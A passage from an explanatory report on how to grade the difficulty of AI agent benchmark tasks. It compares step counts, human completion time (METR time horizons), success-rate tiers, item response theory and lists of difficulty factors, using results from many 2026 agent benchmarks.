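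Some agents instead stop too soon. In *DeployBench*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked agents to install research software on a new computer and get it ready to run an experiment from the published paper. In 102 of the 181 failed runs, the agent ended the task itself instead of running out of time or steps. GPT-5.4-Mini did this in 42 of its 47 failures. Its failed runs lasted 5.8 minutes on average, compared with 10.2 minutes for its successful ones.

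As on Toolathlon, a task's observed length therefore depends partly on whether the agents that fail it tend to persist or give up.

### Short fixes that no agent found

For 12 of the 55 SWE-bench tasks that no agent solved, the developers' fix changed only two to eight lines in a single file. Human raters estimated that four of the 12 would take less than 15 minutes and the other eight between 15 minutes and an hour.

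Mehtiyev and Assunção compared these tasks with 25 that also need small fixes in one file but that every agent solved. The fixes were similar in size, averaging 4.75 changed lines for the unsolved tasks and 3.76 for the solved ones. Only five of the 90 task features they tested differed significantly between the two groups, about as many as one would expect by chance. The clearest difference was in the number of failing tests that the fix had to make pass, which averaged 2.42 for the unsolved tasks and 1.24 for the solved ones.

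One of the unsolved tasks concerns matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. On some high-resolution screens, matplotlib doubles a chart's resolution and keeps the original value in a separate variable. The bug is that matplotlib saves the doubled value with the chart, then doubles it again when it loads the chart. A resolution of 200 dots per inch becomes 400 after the chart is saved and loaded once, and 800 after the second time.

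The developers' fix is three lines that restore the original value just before the chart is saved. The best agent took 61 steps. It found the right file and understood the doubling, but it tried to prevent the doubling by editing four files that control how charts appear on screen, and its solution failed the tests.

The hard part of this task is deciding whether to change how charts are displayed or how they are saved. Neither the three lines nor the 61 steps measure how hard that decision is.

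The other tasks had similar problems. The best agents found the right file in all 12 tasks and edited it in ten. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute ten of the 12 failures to poor judgement about which part of the program to change, or how much of it. In the other two failures, one agent abandoned a correct fix partway through, and another used the wrong commands for formatting mathematical text.

Some of the 12 tasks may be faulty rather than hard. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It had audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those had serious flaws, such as tests that reject working fixes. If the 12 short tasks have flaws at the same rate, about seven of them are faulty. Mehtiyev and Assunção judged the agents'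 solutions against the developers' fix, which isn't enough to rule out faulty tasks.

### Similar scores with 33 steps and 160

Newer agents vary widely in how many steps they take on the same tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 programming tasks written by experienced engineers. The median reference solution changes 471 lines, far more than the short fixes in SWE-bench. Each model attempted each task five times, with partial credit for incomplete solutions. A step is one model turn, and the times include grading.

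| Model | Score | Median steps | Median minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3 | 160 | 80 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 33 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5 | 127 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0 | 166 | 40 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5 | 137 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5 | 160 | 51 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2 | 73 | 69 |

GPT-6 Astra took about a fifth as many steps as Claude Opus 5.5, and the difference between their scores is small enough to be due to chance. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took as many steps as Opus but scored less than half as high. If a benchmark called every task with more than 100 steps "hard", most of these tasks would be hard based on Opus's runs and very few based on Astra's.

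Astra's steps were probably larger. Dividing the median time by the median number of steps gives about 65 seconds per step for Astra and 30 for Opus. The tools may explain some of the difference, because each model used the kind of tools its provider favours. Astra worked entirely through a command shell, while Gemini had seven separate tools. But Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok all had the same six tools, and their median step counts ranged from 73 to 160.

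An agent's step count can depend less on the scaffold than on the model. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 4 Sonnet took a median of 60 steps in OpenHands and 56 in SWE-agent, although the OpenHands instructions were 16 times as long.

Within each of the seven models, the number of steps in a run had almost no relation to its score. The correlations ranged from −0.15 to +0.17, so step count accounted for at most 3% of the variation in a model's scores.

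The two sets of tasks are very different, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the SWE-bench finding that every agent's failures were longer. SWE-bench Verified includes tasks that every agent solved, while Vrdoljak and colleagues chose tasks that are difficult for current models. Having few easy tasks to produce short, successful runs should weaken the correlation. The study also replaced 84 runs that had reached a limit on steps or on the length of the model's output, and these may have included some of the longest failures.

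### One command, eleven operations

Even for a single run, the length depends on what counts as a step. In DeployBench, all five models used the OpenHands scaffold and worked mostly by running shell commands. One command can contain several subcommands. For example, `apt install gcc && pip install numpy && python test.py` has three, which install a compiler, install a Python library and run a test. Wang and colleagues counted both commands and subcommands.

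| Model | Tasks solved | Steps | Commands | Subcommands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 51.0% | 44.5 | 37.2 | 178.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.1% | 58.7 | 53.3 | 143.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 27.5% | 57.8 | 55.3 | 84.5 |
| Grok-4.20 | 11.8% | 15.2 | 10.4 | 115.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 7.8% | 21.7 | 19.9 | 75.3 |

Grok-4.20 had the shortest runs counted in steps or in commands, but it put about 11 subcommands in each command. Counted in subcommands, its runs were longer than those of Gemini-3.1-Pro, which issued five times as many commands. GPT-5.3-Codex ranked third by steps and first by subcommands.

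Some of Gemini's steps did not advance the installation. An agent can tell the shell how long to wait for a slow command, such as a large download. GPT-5.3-Codex set this waiting time on every command, but Gemini set it on only 2%. The shell therefore often stopped waiting before Gemini's command had finished, which added steps to the log.

Subcommands aren't an ideal unit either. Opening a folder counts as one, and so does compiling an operating system, which some DeployBench tasks require.

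The unit matters even more when an agent can write a program that calls its tools. In *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of agent on 34 tasks from MCP-Bench, using three GPT models. The first kind called its tools one at a time, and each turn consisted of one call and the reasoning after it. The second kind wrote a program that made all the calls, and each run of the program counted as a turn.

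The first kind of agent often needed dozens of turns, while the second finished most tasks in one. Both kinds completed the tasks about equally well in most cases. A scale based on turns could therefore put the same task in the top tier for one agent and the bottom tier for the other, even though both are about equally likely to succeed.

The agents that wrote programs did worse on some of the three-server tasks, usually because the program left out something the task required, such as a conditional step. An agent that calls its tools one at a time can sometimes notice and correct such omissions as it goes. Felendler and colleagues conclude that programs suit tasks with a predictable structure, while separate calls suit tasks in which the agent has to read each result before deciding what to do next. The number of turns in a code-writing agent's run may therefore be a better measure of how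 often it had to reconsider than of how much work it did.

### Harder tasks usually do take longer

Despite these problems, the observed length of a run contains some information about difficulty. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 runs by five models on tasks from four benchmarks: HotpotQA, which asks questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia; BFCL, which tests tool calls over several turns; GAIA; and the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench.

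| Benchmark | Successful runs | Steps when successful | Steps when failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 64% | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| GAIA | 33% | 4.0 | 7.8 |
| BFCL | 41% | 11.5 | 9.6 |
| τ²-Bench | 50% | 12.6 | 15.8 |

GAIA and HotpotQA both require finding information, and GAIA is the harder of the two. Its runs were about 50% longer, whether they succeeded or failed. Failed runs were longer than successful ones on every benchmark except BFCL. Fan and colleagues attribute the exception to BFCL's rules, which end a round as soon as the model does anything other than call a tool. This cuts many failed runs short.

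However, among the four benchmarks, those with longer runs aren't always harder. Runs on τ²-Bench were two to three times as long as runs on GAIA, but they succeeded more often. A customer-service conversation needs many turns even when each one is easy.

Web agents also succeed less often in longer runs. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports this for all three sizes of web agent it trained on the same data, with a steeper fall on harder benchmarks. This fits the idea that harder tasks need more steps, but the same pattern would appear if agents took extra steps when they got lost.

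The larger Fara-1.5 models solved more tasks and took fewer steps on average. On Online-Mind2Web, success rose from 57.3% for the smallest model to 72.3% for the largest. On SWE-bench, by contrast, the agents that solved a task usually took more steps than those that failed it. The three Fara-1.5 models share the same tools and training data, so they probably work in similar ways, and the larger ones may waste fewer steps. The SWE-bench agents have different scaffolds and habits, and some of the weakest skip the reading and testing that add steps to a careful run.

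The link between length and difficulty also depends on how difficulty is measured. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites earlier research in which the number of tokens a coding agent used was only weakly related to how hard experts thought the task was. Mehtiyev and Assunção found a clearer link because they measured difficulty by how many agents failed. Agents and experts may find different tasks hard, as the 12 short fixes suggest.

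### When observed length can grade tasks

Observed length can help rank tasks if the same agents attempt all of them with the same tools, limits and definition of a step. Counts from different agents should not be mixed, because a 30-step run in the invented example could come from the thorough agent on task A or the hasty agent on the harder task B. But each agent's own step counts put the four tasks in the right order, so a benchmark's makers could rank the tasks separately for each agent and then average the ranks. They would also need several runs per task, because the length of one run depends so much on chance.

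Comparing tasks by length is reasonable when they are similar, such as two bug fixes, but not when they differ as much as a bug fix and a customer-service call.

Successful and failed runs should be analyzed separately. The length of a successful run is an upper limit on the steps that agent needed, while the length of a failed run depends heavily on when the agent gives up. But on the hardest tasks, successful runs come mostly from the strongest agents, so an average over only successful runs would reflect how those agents work. The comparison should therefore again be within one agent.

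Like MobileGym's difficulty levels, the resulting tiers apply only to the agents that produced them, so a new model that does more in each turn would need its own tiers.

Anyone who has run enough agents to measure length this way also knows their success rates, which measure difficulty more directly. Length is most useful when success rates can't separate the tasks, as with the 29 SWE-bench tasks that every agent solved. If most agents needed twice as many steps for one of those tasks as for another, the first probably involves more work. Length is much less useful for the 55 tasks that no agent solved, because an agent may give up early on a very hard bug or spend 61 steps on one that needs a three-line fix.

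## Other ways to grade: human time, measured success and lists of causes

Researchers can grade a task by how long it takes people, how often agents fail it, or what makes it hard, instead of counting steps or tools. Each method avoids some problems with counts but has its own.

### Human time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, grades tasks by how long skilled people take to finish them. This method doesn't require a definition of a step, and its results don't depend on how any particular agent works. GAIA's question writers also recorded their times, but its difficulty levels aren't based on them.

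METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR sets a task's human time. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and they work as fast as they can. The human time is usually the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so one hour and four hours give two hours. When METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.

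Each agent then attempts every task, usually six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the logarithm of the human time. On a logarithmic scale, going from 5 minutes to 10 counts as much as going from 5 hours to 10. The curve has the form

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time and β sets how steeply success falls. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

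Suppose an agent attempts four tasks six times each:

| Human time | Successful runs | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 5 of 6 (83%) | 82% |
| 1 hour | 4 of 6 (67%) | 68% |
| 4 hours | 2 of 6 (33%) | 32% |
| 8 hours | 1 of 6 (17%) | 18% |

The best-fitting curve crosses 50% at two hours, so the agent has a two-hour horizon, although none of the tasks took people two hours. Its 80% horizon is about 35 minutes. Both horizons measure how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions.

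### METR's latest figures

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a 50% horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the second figure literally, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The newest models failed few tasks even in the larger set that METR (2026) released in January, and the 50% point can't be estimated precisely from so few failures. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

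METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

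The trend is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend to allow for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons changed more. Including failed human attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raised them by 28% to 47%. For example, if two people finish a task in two hours and two others give up after six, METR's method records two hours, which makes the task look shorter than it probably is.

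ErnestScribbler could not test another possible bias. If METR gives its harder tasks to more skilled people, the human times for those tasks will be too short compared with those for the easier ones, which could also change the doubling time.

### How well human time predicts success

Human time predicts an agent's average success over many tasks much better than its success on any one of them. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If human time alone determined difficulty, GPT-5 would have close to a 50% chance of success on each of these tasks, and six runs would all have the same result on only about 3% to 5% of them, rather than about two-thirds.

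The short SWE-bench fixes that people judged quick and no agent solved are another example of human time missing what makes a task hard.

In its first paper on time horizons, METR also looked at how "messy" tasks were and found that agents did worse on messier ones. METR's tasks are fairly clean, with complete instructions and automatic tests for success, while ordinary jobs often involve other people and goals that no program can check. A clean task and a messy one can take a person equally long, so messiness adds information that human time leaves out. In later work, METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

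The November update includes some tasks that require this kind of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, Newsroom America reports.

The relation between human time and success also varies by subject. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a two-hour programming task and a two-hour task in another field may belong in different difficulty tiers. METR's human times also reflect people who are new to a project, and someone who already knew the code might finish much faster.

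METR does avoid one weakness of step counts. It treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because anyone could split up the work. Counting steps would rank the full set among the hardest tasks in any benchmark.

### A constant failure rate per minute

To explain METR's early results, Ord proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. If so, the agent's 50% time horizon is a half-life, as in radioactive decay.

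Under this model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. For the agent in the earlier example, that is 39 minutes, close to the 35 minutes from METR's type of curve. The two models differ more on long tasks. For the eight-hour task, a constant failure rate predicts 6% success, while METR's type of curve predicts 18%.

Later analyses suggested that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, describes how Hamilton fitted a curve with an adjustable shape. A shape value of 1 means a constant failure rate, and a lower value means a falling one. Hamilton found a value of about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. Ord then changed position, writing in 2026 that AI agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life".

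Zhao argues that a success curve alone can't settle this, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of four hours on the half of all tasks that suit it well, and 30 minutes on the half that suit it badly.

| Human time | Tasks that suit the agent | Tasks that don't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 84% | 25% | 55% |
| 2 hours | 71% | 6% | 38% |
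| 4 hours | 50% | 0.4% | 25% |

The failure rate is constant within each group. But the average success rate falls only to 38% at two hours, while a single constant failure rate would lower it to 30%. Someone who saw only the averages could conclude that the failure rate falls during a task.

Running each task twice helps separate the two explanations. In this example, the two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 38% of the time on average, which is exactly the success rate for one run of a two-hour task. A constant failure rate always produces this match, because two one-hour runs carry the same total risk as one two-hour run. If all one-hour tasks were equally hard, the two runs would both succeed only 30% of the time.

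In Zhao's model, repeated runs on METR's tasks imply that the failure rate rises during a task, the opposite of what Hamilton's fits suggest. If the failure rate were constant, the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times out of four would be shorter than its ordinary 50% horizon by a factor of 4. In measurements by Merlet Echavarría that Zhao cites, the factor was only about 2.3 to 2.4.

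This conclusion depends on the first hour of a long task being as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a similar assumption in four experiments with two open models on an artificial task, and the assumption was wrong each time. Models were less accurate on the same first steps when the task had twice as many steps in total. The largest single cause was that the longer version had longer lists in the prompt.

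The dispute doesn't much affect ranking tasks by human time, because agents fail at longer tasks more often whether the failure rate per minute is constant, rising or falling. The dispute matters more for predicting success on tasks much longer or shorter than those tested.

### Grading by results

A more direct method is to run several agents and see how often they succeed. Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues did this for 381 WebArena tasks in *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026). They ran one simple agent five times with each of five models, for 25 attempts per task. They graded a task easy if all 25 attempts succeeded, hard if none did, and medium otherwise.

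This takes no human labelling, but it does take 9,525 runs. It also makes the grades depend on the models, as the results for each model show:

| Models used for grading | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 29 | 84 | 268 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL 72B | 54 | 87 | 240 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 62 | 103 | 216 |
| GPT-4.1 | 87 | 81 | 213 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74 | 88 | 219 |
| All five together | 14 | 209 | 158 |

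Only 14 tasks are easy for all five models. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest, always solved 29, but at least one stronger model failed at least once on 15 of those. The models are from 2024 and 2025, so many tasks would probably drop out of the hard tier if current models were tested.

The strict rules leave 55% of the tasks in the medium tier, which includes both tasks solved once in 25 attempts and tasks solved 24 times. The tiers also depend on the number of runs. With one run per model instead of five, 188 tasks were hard and 38 were easy. Zambrano and colleagues note that further runs could shrink the hard tier again.

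They then had the agents work from a plan, and the agents completed 45 of the 158 hard tasks at least once. They credit planning, but luck could explain some of these successes, because the agents made at least 180 more attempts at each hard task in the planning experiments. If an agent has a 2% chance of completing a task and its runs are independent, it has a 60% chance of failing 25 times in a row, but a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 180 attempts. Running the agents equally often without plans would have shown how much planning helped.

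A success rate also doesn't show why a task is hard. In one failed run, the agent had to reduce a product's price by 10%. It entered the right price but did not save it, then kept lowering the price until step 30. Many of the tasks labeled "hard" involve several websites, which might explain their difficulty, but Zambrano and colleagues also suspect problems with the shopping and code-management sites themselves.

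### Estimating difficulty and ability together

Simple success rates can mislead when different agents attempt different tasks. A task that only strong agents have attempted will look easier than it is. Item response theory, a method from exam research, corrects for this by estimating each task's difficulty and each agent's ability together. In its simplest form,

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

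where a is the agent's ability and d is the task's difficulty. When they are equal, the agent succeeds half the time.

Suppose agent A succeeds 80% of the time on task 1 and 50% of the time on task 2. Agent B succeeds 50% of the time on task 1 and has never attempted task 2.

1. Set the difficulty of task 1 to 0, since only differences matter.
2. Agent B succeeds on task 1 half the time, so its ability is also 0.
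3. Agent A has odds of 4 to 1 on task 1, so its ability is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39.
4. Agent A succeeds on task 2 half the time, so that task's difficulty is also 1.39.
5. Agent B's ability is therefore 1.39 below the difficulty of task 2, which gives it odds of 1 to 4, or a 20% chance.

Raw success rates would give a worse comparison. If agent A had attempted only task 2, both tasks would have a success rate of 50% and look equally hard. Agent A's result on task 1 shows that their difficulty differs. With many agents and tasks, a computer finds the agent abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results at once.

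*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) applied item response theory to 26 AIs and 228 tasks to test METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. The assumption mostly holds, but tasks that take people from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AIs. Moving from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A difficulty scale with a boundary at 15 minutes would put tasks of about equal difficulty in different tiers.

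The method can also allow tasks with the same human time to differ in difficulty. In an analysis by Moss that Zhao describes, doing this changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. The horizon depends on whether 80% means the success rate on a typical task of that length or the average over all such tasks. The two differ because a few very hard tasks can lower the average without affecting the typical task.

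The simple model in item response theory still can't give a finite difficulty to a task that every agent always solves or that none ever solves. That would apply to 172 of Zambrano and colleagues' 381 tasks unless the researchers added an assumption about how difficulties are spread. The model also places all agents on one scale of ability, so if agent B were especially good at the kind of work in task 2, the 20% prediction would be too low.

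### Listing what makes a task hard

Some researchers instead describe the causes of difficulty. *OmniaBench* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,431 tasks in simulated consumer, business and office applications. Its companion paper, *AgentOmnia* (Jiang, Xin and colleagues, 2026), uses the same system to create training tasks. Each task has a yes-or-no tag for each of eight factors, and one of its factors is marked as the main one. Jiang and colleagues chose this approach over estimating difficulty only from trajectory length, the number of tool calls or model performance.

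The case for this method is that designers can assign the tags before any agent attempts the task, and the tags suggest why an agent might fail. In one *OmniaBench* task, the agent has to check a law firm's case file and add new evidence only if the case is paused but not closed. It also has to notice that an existing piece of evidence is linked to itself. One successful run took 21 steps, but the step count doesn't show that the task includes a condition and a faulty record.

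Jiang and colleagues report success rates by main factor for Qwen3-30B and for AgentOmnia, the same model after further training. The task counts in the table follow from their percentages and add up to 354, the number of multi-turn tasks in *OmniaBench*'s "challenging" subset.

| Main factor | What makes the task hard | Tasks | Qwen3-30B | AgentOmnia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous goal and constraints | A vague request, or unstated preferences and rules | 81 | 14% | 37% |
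| Tools and parameters | Similar tools, or inputs the agent must work out | 49 | 20% | 53% |
| Structured information | Many records to filter, combine or compare | 19 | 11% | 47% |
| Long context and several documents | Evidence spread across long outputs or files | 44 | 9% | 57% |
| Changing multi-step plans | Long dependencies, branches or replanning | 56 | 20% | 50% |
| Inconsistent sources | Missing, outdated or conflicting information | 14 | 29% | 50% |
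| Gradual disclosure | Important facts that emerge during the task | 41 | 15% | 51% |
| Risk and clarification | Irreversible actions, or a need to confirm or refuse | 50 | 22% | 54% |

### Do the factors predict failure better than counts?

These results give little reason to think so, because even if all eight groups of tasks were equally hard, chance would produce differences this large about half the time for either model. AgentOmnia's low score on ambiguous requests may be real, since indirect wording also caused many failures in TRAJECT-Bench, but it is only one of eight comparisons.

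The order of the factors also changes with the model, so a list of causes doesn't by itself give a ranking that holds for every agent. Tasks with long contexts or several documents had the lowest success rate for Qwen3-30B and the highest for AgentOmnia. AgentOmnia's training tasks used the same eight factors, which may have removed some of the original differences.

Counts sometimes separate tasks much more clearly. On MCPAgentBench's daily tasks, average success fell from about 90% with one tool to 49% with the longest combinations. Comparing this drop with *OmniaBench*'s results isn't fair, because the tasks are different and *OmniaBench*'s challenging subset leaves out most of the short ones. Shen and colleagues chose the subset's 354 multi-turn tasks by taking the one with the longest reference chain of tool calls in each of 354 subject areas. So they relied on length to pick difficult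 tasks, even though the benchmark also lists other causes of difficulty.

The analysis by factor also uses only each task's main factor, so a task with one source of difficulty can appear in the same row as a task with five. Neither paper reports whether success falls as the number of factors rises. Two conflicting records would get the same tag as two hundred, because the tags don't measure amounts. One factor, changing multi-step plans, includes long chains of dependencies, so the tags partly overlap with step counts.

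Other results from *OmniaBench* do support looking beyond the number of steps and tools. Its 60 tasks about scheduling, allocation and similar problems offer the agent an average of only 8 tools, compared with 65 for the multi-turn tasks. Yet 20 of the 22 models did worse on these 60 tasks. GPT-5.5, for example, solved 38% of them and 55% of the multi-turn tasks. The hard part is probably satisfying several constraints at once, which none of the eight factors clearly covers.

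Shen and colleagues also classified the errors that Claude Opus 4.7 made. Poor planning accounted for 36.7% of them and broken constraints for another 16.5%. The model failing to review its work or giving up too early was the main source of 31%. Mistakes in tool calls were much less common.

A better test would include tasks of every length and compare how well step counts, factors, and both together predict which tasks new agents will fail. The factors would be worth the extra labelling if they improved those predictions for tasks with the same number of steps.
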